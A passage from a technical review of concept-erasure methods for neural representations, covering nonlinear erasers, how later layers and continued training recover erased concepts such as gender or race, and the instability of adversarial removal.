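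Akbari and colleagues also describe how a weaker test could have misled them. They trained a single, larger network to erase gender without the second step. Neural-network probes then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers compressed the erased representation into fewer dimensions, the neural-network probes reached a similar accuracy. The information was still in the representation before compression, but in a form that was hard for those probes to learn.

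With task labels and a fine-tuned BERT, Obliviator took about 5,600 of its 5,900 seconds to lower accuracy on the erased concept from 63 per cent to chance. It may also return a much smaller representation. At one intermediate stage, with gender accuracy near 60 per cent and profession accuracy around 85 per cent, only three numbers per biography remained. Avitan and colleagues note that such an output can't simply replace the original activations inside the model. It can still serve as input to a new classifier.

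### Following a nonlinear probe's gradient

Other erasers keep the representation's original size and move each example to where a nonlinear probe can't classify it. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, introduced iterative gradient-based projection, or IGBP. It trains a nonlinear probe f whose score is zero on the boundary between the classes, and then makes the edit

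x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The formula treats the probe as if it were linear near x, and moves x to the point where that linear approximation is zero. With a linear probe, this is the projection that INLP uses. IGBP then trains another probe on the edited data and repeats the process until it meets a stopping criterion, which the user supplies.

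Each INLP projection shrinks the representation, and enough of them reduce it to zero. IGBP moves different examples in different directions, so it doesn't have to flatten the whole dataset along one direction each time. Iskander and colleagues argue that IGBP therefore loses little information besides the concept it erases.

The running example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the probe multiplies the two activations. At (c, zc) its score is zc², its gradient is (zc, c), and the squared length of the gradient is 2c². One step gives

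x′ = (c/2, zc/2)

The X is now half its original size but the same shape, and the product still has the sign of z. Repeating the step with the same kind of probe halves the X again. The concept remains perfectly readable after any number of rounds, while the useful quantity c shrinks towards zero. Other probes would give different steps, but if the boundary is curved, the linear approximation can be a poor estimate of how far to move.

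MANCE, the eraser that Avitan and colleagues propose, also follows a probe's gradient but restricts where it can go. Its premise is that natural representations occupy a thin, curved region of the available space, called a manifold, and that edits which leave this region damage other information. In each round, MANCE treats every example as follows:

1. It finds the nearest unedited representations and computes the main directions in which they vary.
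2. It keeps only the part of the probe's gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
3. It moves the example by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

The procedure runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch first. Avitan and colleagues mention a stopping rule based on the margin of MANCE's own probe, meaning how far its scores lie from the boundary between the classes. For the reported results, however, they scored the edited representations during the run and chose the round at which accuracy on the concept was closest to chance, as long as accuracy on a control concept had not fallen by more than a set amount. The control for gender was profession.

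The next table compares the methods when the permitted loss was three percentage points. The 39 text settings pair each of the 13 models with each of the three concepts. The last column counts only the settings in which a method stayed within that limit.

| Eraser | Average accuracy above chance, in points | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
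| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

MANCE++ does much better than the others here, but its zero leakage should be interpreted with caution. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round using the same test data they used to report the result, which gives an iterative eraser many opportunities to reach chance-level probe performance. They did this for all the iterative erasers, so it affects the absolute numbers more than the ranking. The only test probe was the small network with 128 hidden units, weaker than the 512-unit network that MANCE used for erasure. They don't report results for a support vector machine, the probe that revealed the failure in Akbari and colleagues' experiment. They acknowledge that leakage is measured under a fixed probe and doesn't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

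The comparison may also underestimate Obliviator. In a timing test on gender, Avitan and colleagues ran it for 24 seconds, with 7,200 training examples per setting. In Akbari and colleagues' tests on unmodified BERT and DeepSeek representations of biographies, it needed 7 to 29 minutes to reach chance. A faster processor and a smaller sample explain some of the difference, but Obliviator may have stopped before it finished.

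To test the manifold idea, Avitan and colleagues ran a version of MANCE without the restriction on directions. It left accuracy 5.7 to 10.0 points above chance, depending on the permitted loss. But this version also dropped the separate distance limit for each example, so the result doesn't show how much of MANCE's advantage comes from the manifold.

### Does complete erasure have to destroy everything else?

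Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claim to prove that complete nonlinear erasure is impossible without losing all useful information. Their subject is the removal of harmful concepts from language models, but the theorem is general. It assumes that the representation x has finite variance, that the concept z takes a finite number of values, and that x and z are statistically dependent. It measures damage by mean squared distance, possibly with some directions weighted more heavily. It then states that any nonconstant eraser r whose output is independent of z satisfies

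E‖r(x) − x‖² > E‖x − E[x]‖²

The right-hand side is the damage from replacing every representation with the overall average. If the inequality were true, complete erasure would always do more damage than this replacement, unless erasure also replaced every representation with the average. Yang and colleagues interpret the result as a consequence of entangled concepts, but the theorem doesn't assume any particular kind of entanglement.

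The theorem is false as stated, and the running example is a counterexample. The eraser that maps (c, zc) to (c, 0) removes the concept completely, because its output is independent of z, but it preserves c and so is not constant. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every representation with the average, (0, 0).

The mistake in the proof is the step from "r(x) is independent of z" to "r(x) is constant once z is known." Independence means only that r(x) has the same distribution for every value of z. In the example, c has the same distribution in both classes but still varies within each one. The step would be valid if the concept determined the whole representation, but then there would be no other information to preserve.

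Yang and colleagues also point to practical failures of circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The defended model produced malformed or repetitive text for 39 per cent of one set of attack prompts. This is a drawback of circuit breakers, but other methods may not share it.

### The costs that are unavoidable

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the task is correlated with the concept. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of happy and sad posts and equal numbers from two groups of writers, but 80 per cent of one group's posts are happy and 20 per cent of the other's. If a representation is independent of the group, any classifier that uses it must predict "happy" at the same rate, q, for both groups. At least |0.8 − q| of the predictions for the first group are wrong, and at least |0.2 − q| of those for the second. The average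 of these is never below 0.3, so accuracy can't exceed 70 per cent.

In an experiment with this structure, Akbari and colleagues erased the writer's race, as inferred from dialect, from representations of social-media posts, and varied how strongly race was associated with sentiment in the data. The table shows the accuracy of predicting sentiment before erasure and after Obliviator had reduced the accuracy of predicting race to 55 per cent. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for data with the same imbalance.

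| Share of happy posts from one racial group | Before erasure | After erasure | Highest possible under full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 70% |

With no association, near-complete erasure caused a drop of less than one point, contrary to what one would expect from the theorem. The drop grew quickly as the association strengthened, and by much more than the calculation requires. At 80 per cent, full independence requires a drop of at least 2.4 points on data with that imbalance, but the measured drop was 14.6 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the representation are related. Part of the drop could therefore come from the data used to fit the eraser.

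The same calculation helps explain MANCE's worst results, which come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Avitan and colleagues erased one facial attribute at a time and measured the damage to five others. When they erased "Male" and measured the five attributes least correlated with it, MANCE++ reduced "Male" to chance with an average loss of no more than one point. With the five most correlated attributes, MANCE++ left "Male" 37.3 points above chance even with a permitted loss of five points, the same result as LEACE.

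One of those five attributes was wearing lipstick, which has a correlation of about 0.8 with "Male". Suppose that half the photographs show men and half show someone wearing lipstick. Then 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men wear it, and no representation independent of gender allows more than 60 per cent accuracy on lipstick. If accuracy on lipstick was 90 per cent before erasure, it falls by at least 30 points, which alone lowers the average over the five attributes by at least six points. Under these assumptions, no eraser could remove gender completely and stay within the five-point limit unless accuracy on the other attributes improved.

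However, erasing a concept can damage other tasks even when their correlation with it is low. In the running example, c and zc are each independent of z, but together they reveal it, so an eraser can keep either one but not both. If one task depends on the sign of c and another on the sign of zc, complete erasure must damage at least one of them.

Task labels can help an eraser preserve the information a task needs. On biographies, Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved profession better when it had profession labels. With those labels and representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model than BERT, it reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy.

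## Why later layers can make an erased concept readable again

Linear probes that fail at an erased layer can work again further up, even when the network's weights stay fixed.

A later layer can make an erased concept readable again only by applying a nonlinear step or using information from outside the erased vector. A purely linear layer acting on the erased vector alone could not do this, because if two classes have the same average representation, they still have the same average after any matrix multiplication and constant shift.

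### A nonlinear layer exposes what the eraser left

In the X-shaped representation (c, zc), both classes average (0, 0), so a linear eraser changes nothing. The next layer can still compute

|c + zc| − |c − zc| = 2z|c|

When z is +1, the first term is 2|c| and the second is 0. When z is −1, the two values swap, so the result always has the same sign as z.

A network can easily compute absolute values. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). Four such units are enough to compute the formula above. A linear probe on their outputs has an AUROC of 1 and an R² of 0.64, compared with an AUROC of 0.5 and an R² of 0 at the erased layer.

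An ordinary ReLU layer can turn the difference in spread that LEACE leaves behind into a difference in averages, even if it hasn't learned this formula. A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so its average output depends on both the average and the spread of its inputs. For example, a unit that takes c + zc as input receives 2c in one class and 0 in the other, so its average output is 0.8 in the first class and 0 in the second. Fel and colleagues give this explanation for the recovery they saw in DINOv2.

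### Attention brings the concept in from other tokens

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and computes a separate representation for each. Its attention layers add a weighted sum of information from other tokens to each token's representation. If someone erases gender only from the representation of a résumé's last token, the next attention layer can copy it back from an earlier token.

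Applying the eraser to every token doesn't always stop a later layer from making the concept readable again. Suppose the input has two tokens, and one activation is z on the first and −z on the second. The average over the two tokens is 0, so an eraser fitted to that average removes nothing. If an attention layer then gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2, it produces 0.8z − 0.2z = 0.6z.

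An eraser fitted to individual tokens also leaves clues in neighboring words. For example, an eraser for parts of speech stops a linear probe from reading a word's part of speech from that word's own representation, but the probe can still guess it from the previous word. The word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, and attention can bring that clue into the word's own representation.

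### Later layers compute the concept again

Networks often build a concept out of simpler features, and these can survive the erasure. Suppose a is +1 if the words in a post are positive and −1 if they are negative, and b is +1 if the events it describes are good and −1 if they are bad. A post is sarcastic when the two disagree, so the sarcasm label is s = −ab. If all four combinations are equally common, neither a nor b covaries with s. LEACE therefore turns (a, b, s) into (a, b, 0), and a later layer that detects disagreement between a and b computes s again. The arithmetic resembles the ReLU example, but here the later layer may have learned it because it was useful for the task.

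### Spatial extent in an astronomy model

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, erased a concept from AION-1, a transformer with about 300 million parameters that takes brightness measurements and images of galaxies. Their task was to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion, which indicates how far away the galaxy is. They kept the model's 12 main blocks frozen.

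Zhang and colleagues erased spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside the small circle that the telescope's fibre covers. They averaged each galaxy's token representations after the first block into one vector, fitted LEACE to the vectors of 54,204 galaxies, and applied the resulting map to every token. As a control, they fitted a second eraser after shuffling the spatial-extent values among the galaxies. The second eraser also deletes one direction, but not one chosen for its relation to spatial extent.

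They then fitted new linear probes at each stage and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies. The table gives the R² of these probes.

| Stage | Extent, no erasure | Extent, LEACE | Extent, shuffled control | Redshift, no erasure | Redshift, LEACE | Redshift, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output (erased) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
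| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Spatial extent went from unreadable to almost fully readable within one attention sub-layer. This happened before block 2's feed-forward layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each token separately, so that layer can't be responsible. Attention is the more likely cause, because the eraser removed spatial extent only from the average over tokens, and individual tokens could still have contained it. But attention also includes nonlinear steps, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. Fitting erasers to individual tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

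Redshift followed a different pattern. Its score was 0.105 below normal at the erased layer and 0.054 below at the end, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it recovered only partly. In between, the gap shrank to 0.006 after block 2's attention, then widened over the rest of the network. One possible reason is that a new probe can read spatial extent in whatever direction it appears, whereas the later blocks have fixed weights and may depend on the original direction.

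The control eraser reduced the final redshift score by only 0.011, so most of the loss came from erasing spatial extent specifically. However, that comparison uses only one random shuffle, and the scores measure newly fitted probes, not the model's own redshift predictions.

The model may rely on spatial extent more than the erasure result implies. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, and the R² of the model's actual predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556. The blob supplies a false spatial extent, which could hurt predictions more than having none, so this drop isn't directly comparable to the loss after erasure. Still, a small loss after erasure at one layer is poor evidence that a model makes little use of a concept, because later layers may have recovered it.

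### Memorised text in Pythia-70M

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) saw a weaker recovery in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. The concept was whether the model had memorised a text. They took seven texts that it had memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, and paired each with a paraphrase that it had not memorised. They then trained a linear probe on six of the pairs and tested whether it could classify the texts in the seventh.

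The probe might succeed just because any two versions of a text differ, so Rupa and Andy compared its accuracy with that of a similar probe that told apart two unmemorised paraphrases. The first accuracy minus the second, which they call the memorisation-specific gap, peaked at 0.643 after the fourth layer.

Projecting out the probe direction at that depth reduced the gap there to 0.161. The effect partly persisted at depth five, and the gap partly recovered by depth six, though the recovery was far from complete. The average gap across all six depths fell from 0.323 to 0.193, a loss of about 0.78 when summed over the six depths. The edited depth accounts for 0.48 of this. Since the edit can't affect earlier layers, depths five and six must have lost the remaining 0.30 or so between them.

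An untrained copy of Pythia-70M also had an average gap of 0.188, so the architecture and the choice of texts account for part of the signal. But at depth six the untrained model's gap was close to zero, while the trained model's was 0.241 before the edit, so the signal in the later layers seems to come from training.

The edited model still recited the memorised texts. Its average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116 for each text, so a typical token kept at least 89 per cent of its original probability. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separate from whatever produces the recitation.

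The experiment is only weak evidence that recitation does not need the signal. Deleting the probe direction generally leaves part of the difference between the class averages in place, and here a gap of 0.161 remained. Some of the signal then returned before the model produced its output. Recitation may not need the signal, or it may need only the part that survived or came back.

### Erasing at every layer

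If later layers can restore a concept, one answer is to erase it again at each of them. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. The procedure is:

1. Run the data through the network up to the first layer and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited representations to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to what that layer receives, apply it, and continue to the top.

The order in which erasers are fitted matters because erasing a concept at one layer changes the representations at all later layers. Erasers fitted to the unedited network may therefore fail to remove the whole concept when applied together. Scrubbing also needs an eraser that does little other damage, since damage accumulates across layers. Belrose and colleagues report that applying INLP at several layers makes a language model produce gibberish.

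They used this procedure in the part-of-speech experiment on LLaMA 7B described earlier and repeated the experiment on six other language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about as many again to measure the effect. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte. SAL, the cruder eraser from that experiment, ignores correlations between activations. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

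| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
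| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues interpret the increases as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The LLaMA results fit this well, but three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a predictor that ignores context. Losing parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than such a predictor, so some of the increase probably comes from feeding the layers representations unlike any they were trained on.

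The random control is inconclusive because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the edit. A few random directions out of hundreds or thousands usually contain very little of the variation between tokens.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT at one layer at a time and measured how well the model filled in missing words. Erasure had only a mild effect until layer 8 of 12, and its largest effect was at layer 11. They conclude that the model's use of parts of speech is concentrated there. But single-layer erasure can't distinguish this from the possibility that BERT also uses the information earlier and has more layers left to recover it after an early erasure.

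Scrubbing applies an eraser to the input of each block, but attention and nonlinear units inside the block can recompute the concept and use it before the next eraser removes it. Scrubbing therefore limits how much of the concept one block can pass to the next in linear form, though the network may still use the concept within a block.

The LLaMA and Pythia models in this test date from 2023, and the size of the effect may be different in current models. Belrose and colleagues wrote that scrubbing needed much more validation, particularly on narrower concepts. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, later used scrubbing on a much smaller transformer, with three encoder and three decoder layers. They had trained it from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas, and they tested it on sentence structures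 missing from its training data.

Kumon and Yanaka also found a subnetwork, a part of the model that remains after pruning, that handled one such structure with over 90 per cent accuracy. Scrubbing grammatical information, either phrase boundaries or the relations between words, reduced that accuracy to almost zero in every case except one of the four, when the relations between words were removed in the translation task. They conclude that the subnetwork uses grammar but also has a way of solving the task that doesn't depend on it.

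Repeated erasure isn't always so destructive. In Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy removed four probe directions at each of depths four to six, without retraining, and the targeted probe's accuracy fell to 0.48. Average performance on five standard benchmarks barely changed. However, the unedited model scored only 27 per cent on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25, and 52 per cent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50, so its scores on these two had little room to fall.

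## Training an encoder against a probe that keeps learning

The erasers described so far edit a network's representations and leave its weights fixed. Adversarial concept removal, an older approach, changes the weights. It trains a probe to predict the concept from the representations while training the network to make the probe fail.

A résumé screener trained this way has three parts. The encoder turns a résumé into a representation, the task head turns the representation into a hiring score, and the probe, usually called the adversary, predicts gender from the same representation. If L_task is the error in the hiring score and L_concept is the adversary's error in predicting gender, then

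adversary: minimise L_concept

encoder and task head: minimise L_task − λL_concept

The number λ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to defeating the adversary. RLACE solves a similar game on fixed representations, but here the representations change during training because the encoder that produces them is one of the players.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced a simple way to train all three parts at once. They wanted image classifiers trained on one source of pictures, such as synthetic ones, to work on another, so the concept to remove was the source of the picture. Their method places a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary:

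1. On the way forward, the layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged.
2. On the way back, the adversary's weights receive their ordinary gradient, which improves its predictions.
3. The layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder, whose weights therefore move in the direction that makes those predictions worse.
4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the ordinary gradient from the task head.

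The method is still in use for hiring scores, for example in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026).

Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that gradient descent with a gradient reversal layer converges to a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the probe can improve by changing only its own weights. The longer *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) repeats the claim. But training may not reach a saddle point even when one exists.

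### Why the chase need not end

Suppose the representation is a single activation, xz, where z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and x is the encoder's only weight. The adversary multiplies the activation by its own weight, y, and guesses "woman" if the result is positive. Its guesses are all right when xy is positive and all wrong when xy is negative. The encoder adjusts x to lower xy, and the adversary adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the activation contains no information about gender.

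If both sides update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, then

x′ = x − 0.1y

y′ = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²)

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1 per cent at every step. Starting from (1, 0), the weights move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, ending each loop 37 per cent further out. A step size of 0.01 slows the growth to 0.01 per cent a step. With infinitely small steps, the weights circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

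When x reaches zero, the representation no longer encodes gender, but y is near its largest value, so the next update pushes x past zero. The activation then encodes gender again, with the opposite sign.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes the same oscillation in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a classifier that tells its images from real ones. In the paper's example, the generator and classifier have one weight each, and updating both at the same time moves them farther from equilibrium at every step, whatever the step size.

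Over a full loop, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50 per cent. Yet a new probe trained at almost any moment would classify everyone correctly, because x is zero only briefly. An engineer who watched only this average would wrongly think that the encoder had erased gender.

### When the chase does end

The outward spiral depends on this game and this update rule, and fairly small changes to either can make the weights converge. The table shows how the squared distance changes in the xy game at a step size of 0.1.

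| Update rule | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | +1% |
| Alternating | none overall; the weights follow a closed loop |
| Improved Euler | +0.0025% |
| Extragradient | −0.99% |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty on y | about −9% on average |

The penalty subtracts y²/2 from the adversary's objective, which pushes the adversary's weight towards zero. At this step size, a weaker penalty of 0.05y²/2 would leave the spiral growing. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalties on the classifier's gradient make GAN training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. For a linear adversary, such a penalty amounts to penalising large weights. Adding noise to the data also works, but training the two sides at different speeds did not help in their example. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that training with a newer GAN loss also circles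 without a penalty.

Alternating updates use the new x when computing the new y. The weights then never settle, but their average approaches the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate of 1/T after T steps for bilinear games if an equilibrium lies in the interior of the allowed region. Bilinear games are linear in each player's weights separately. Neural networks generally are not, and averaging their weights over training is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

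Extragradient takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) reports that the method's error shrinks by a steady percentage each step on bilinear games, and that convergence is slower on smooth games that are convex for one side and concave for the other. Convergence still depends on the step sizes, and *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) derives conditions on them.

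Games between neural networks usually fit neither description. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal directly, as a game between the encoder, the task head and the adversary. They assume that training starts near an equilibrium that pulls the weights inward as well as making them rotate. Gradient descent then converges only if the learning rate is small enough. When the rotation r is much stronger than the pull p, the limit is roughly 2p/r². The xy game has no pull, so no learning rate works. In one of their examples, p is 3 and r is about 99, which gives a limit of about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, but this doesn't agree with its own formula.)

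Acuna and colleagues recommend methods such as improved Euler, which averages the gradient at the current position with the gradient after a trial step. It still doesn't converge on the xy game, as the table shows, but it allows larger learning rates when there is some inward pull. In their test on handwritten digits, extragradient couldn't train at learning rates above 0.006 and did worse than plain gradient descent. On a harder task, training on simulated images and testing on real ones, improved Euler raised accuracy from 71.7 to 73.8 per cent. These experiments measured how well the classifier transferred to new images, but not whether a new probe could still tell the two sources apart.

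### What a new probe could still read

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did run that check, on Twitter messages. They used two datasets:

- DIAL, from which they took 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. Its race labels are predictions based on the words in a tweet and its author's location.
- PAN16, from which they took 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. It covers 436 users, whose age and gender human annotators had labelled.

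The encoder, a small recurrent network, had to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. The researchers based the positive and negative labels on emojis, which they removed from the tweets. Task labels and protected attributes were each evenly balanced, so guessing was right 50 per cent of the time.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 per cent in every setting. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its representations. The new probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

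| Task | Attribute | Task, no adversary | Task, with adversary | New probe, no adversary | New probe, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much more remained than the adversary could detect. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 per cent accuracy after 50 passes through the data, while the new probe reached 56.0 per cent. For gender, the new probe's accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than it was on an encoder trained without an adversary.

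The adversary's error can be higher than the best probe's because it measures only one set of weights, trained on a representation that kept changing. The concept is removed only if the best probe one could train on the final representation also has high error. The two errors would match if the adversary reached its optimum after every encoder update, but in practice it takes a small step and then the encoder changes again. A closed-form eraser can avoid this lag because it can be recomputed exactly on the current representation.

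Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder and adversary had removed the attributes from the training tweets but failed to generalise. They trained new probes on 90 per cent of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. These probes still reached between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent accuracy, so the attributes were readable even in the data used for adversarial training. Rare words may explain part of the leak, because the adversary had few chances to train on them. Tweets for which the new probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed.

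### Stronger adversaries and several at once

Elazar and Goldberg increased the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which helped in only some settings. It never reduced the new probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task. For gender, 8,000 units worked best and lowered accuracy from 58.5 to 55.4 per cent. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3 to 54.3 per cent.

Raising λ gave similarly mixed results. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never rose above chance.

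They also trained several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights, hoping each would detect a different trace of the attribute. In the sentiment task, the new probe predicted race with 56.0 per cent accuracy after training with one adversary, 57.4 with two, 56.5 with three and 54.8 with five. The sentiment classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data with five adversaries, and could not learn the task at all with ten. Restarting the adversary from fresh weights every few passes did not improve on these methods.

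The leak was larger when the task and the attribute were correlated. Elazar and Goldberg built a training set in which 80 per cent of one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80 per cent of the other class came from the other group. They trained and tested the new probe on balanced data, so it could not predict race from sentiment alone. Its accuracy was 73.5 per cent without an adversary, 60.6 with one and 58.6 with five. Larger adversaries made the leak worse, at 63.8 to 69.4 per cent.

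### Later corrections and confirmations

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) re-examined the mention task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. The new probe did poorly on fresh samples of both the same kind of text and other kinds, so they concluded that it had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. A probe trained on an encoder that had no adversary also failed to generalise. Some of the original leak may therefore not have been a general encoding of gender, age or race. PAN16, for example, covers so few people that a probe might learn the habits of individual users.

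This doesn't refute the original finding. In the sentiment task, Elazar and Goldberg tested their probe for race on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, and its accuracy rose from 56.0 to 59.7 per cent. The gap between the adversary and a new probe has also appeared elsewhere. In tests by Akbari and colleagues, new nonlinear probes scored well above chance after erasure by competing methods, including AdS, an adversarial method that fine-tunes the language model.

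In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the unwanted attributes during training, but a separate linear probe, a logistic regression, still recovered considerable information about them. The paper suggests that the adversary may have been too weak, or that the attributes may have been correlated with age, which the model had to predict.

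Whether a new probe fails also depends on the kind of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several kinds on erased representations from the DIAL mention task, where always guessing the larger group gives 50.1 per cent accuracy. A four-layer neural network predicted race with 52.9 per cent accuracy, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3 per cent.

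### A concept can be readable without being used

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that a successful probe doesn't always mean adversarial training has failed, since the task head may not use the concept. They also prove that an encoder that keeps the concept can be better for the task than one that removes it, while giving the adversary exactly the same accuracy, which is a more serious problem for the method.

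For example, let m measure an applicant's qualifications, with positive values meaning "hire", and let z again be +1 for women and −1 for men. Half the applicants are borderline, and among these the qualified ones (m = 1) are all women and the unqualified ones (m = −1) are all men. The other half are clear cases, with m = 3 or m = −3 and equal numbers of women and men at each value.

If the representation is m alone, an adversary that guesses gender from the sign of m is right 75 per cent of the time. Changing the representation to m + 0.3z leaves every sign the same, so this adversary is no less accurate, but the borderline applicants now lie 1.3 from the hiring boundary instead of 1. A training objective that rewards a wide margin therefore favours the representation that includes gender. Kumar and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the combined adversarial objective favours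 it too.

The proof assumes a linear encoder layer on top of fixed features, but the paper's experiments also cover cases without these restrictions. The experiments measured a classifier's dependence on the concept by comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier that doesn't use the concept, on examples where the usual correlation between task and concept doesn't hold. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Adversarial training reduced the classifier's dependence on negation, but substantial dependence remained. On two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce dependence on the concept.

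In another test, Kumar and colleagues started with a contradiction classifier that made little use of negation, and adversarial training made it use negation more.

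## Training with a fixed eraser: the concept is rebuilt in another direction

An engineer fits a linear eraser once, leaves it in the network and continues ordinary training. The encoder is then trained only on the task, whereas adversarial training also trains it to defeat a probe. The concept can still come back, because any new encoding that gets past the eraser lowers the task error.

The concept is rebuilt only if the layers below the eraser train. If only the head trains, the erased representation stays the same, so it remains linearly guarded. Once the encoder trains too, the eraser's input changes, and an eraser fitted to the old input can fail to remove the concept.

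### A screener with two copies of gender

Suppose experience x and gender z are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and past hiring scores are y = x + z. The trained screener has the representation (z, x). Its head adds the two activations, so it reproduces the scores exactly.

The engineer projects out the covariance direction, (1, 0). The head now receives (0, x) and outputs x, so its error is −z. It scores women too low and men too high compared with the past scores. The engineer then holds the head fixed and trains the encoder by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. Changing the first activation can't reduce the error, because the eraser sets that activation to zero, but adding some of the gender signal to the second activation can.

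After one step the representation before the eraser is (z, x + 0.1z). After two steps it is (z, x + 0.19z), and after ten it is about (z, x + 0.65z). Training ends at (z, x + z). The head then receives (0, x + z), and the score is x + z again.

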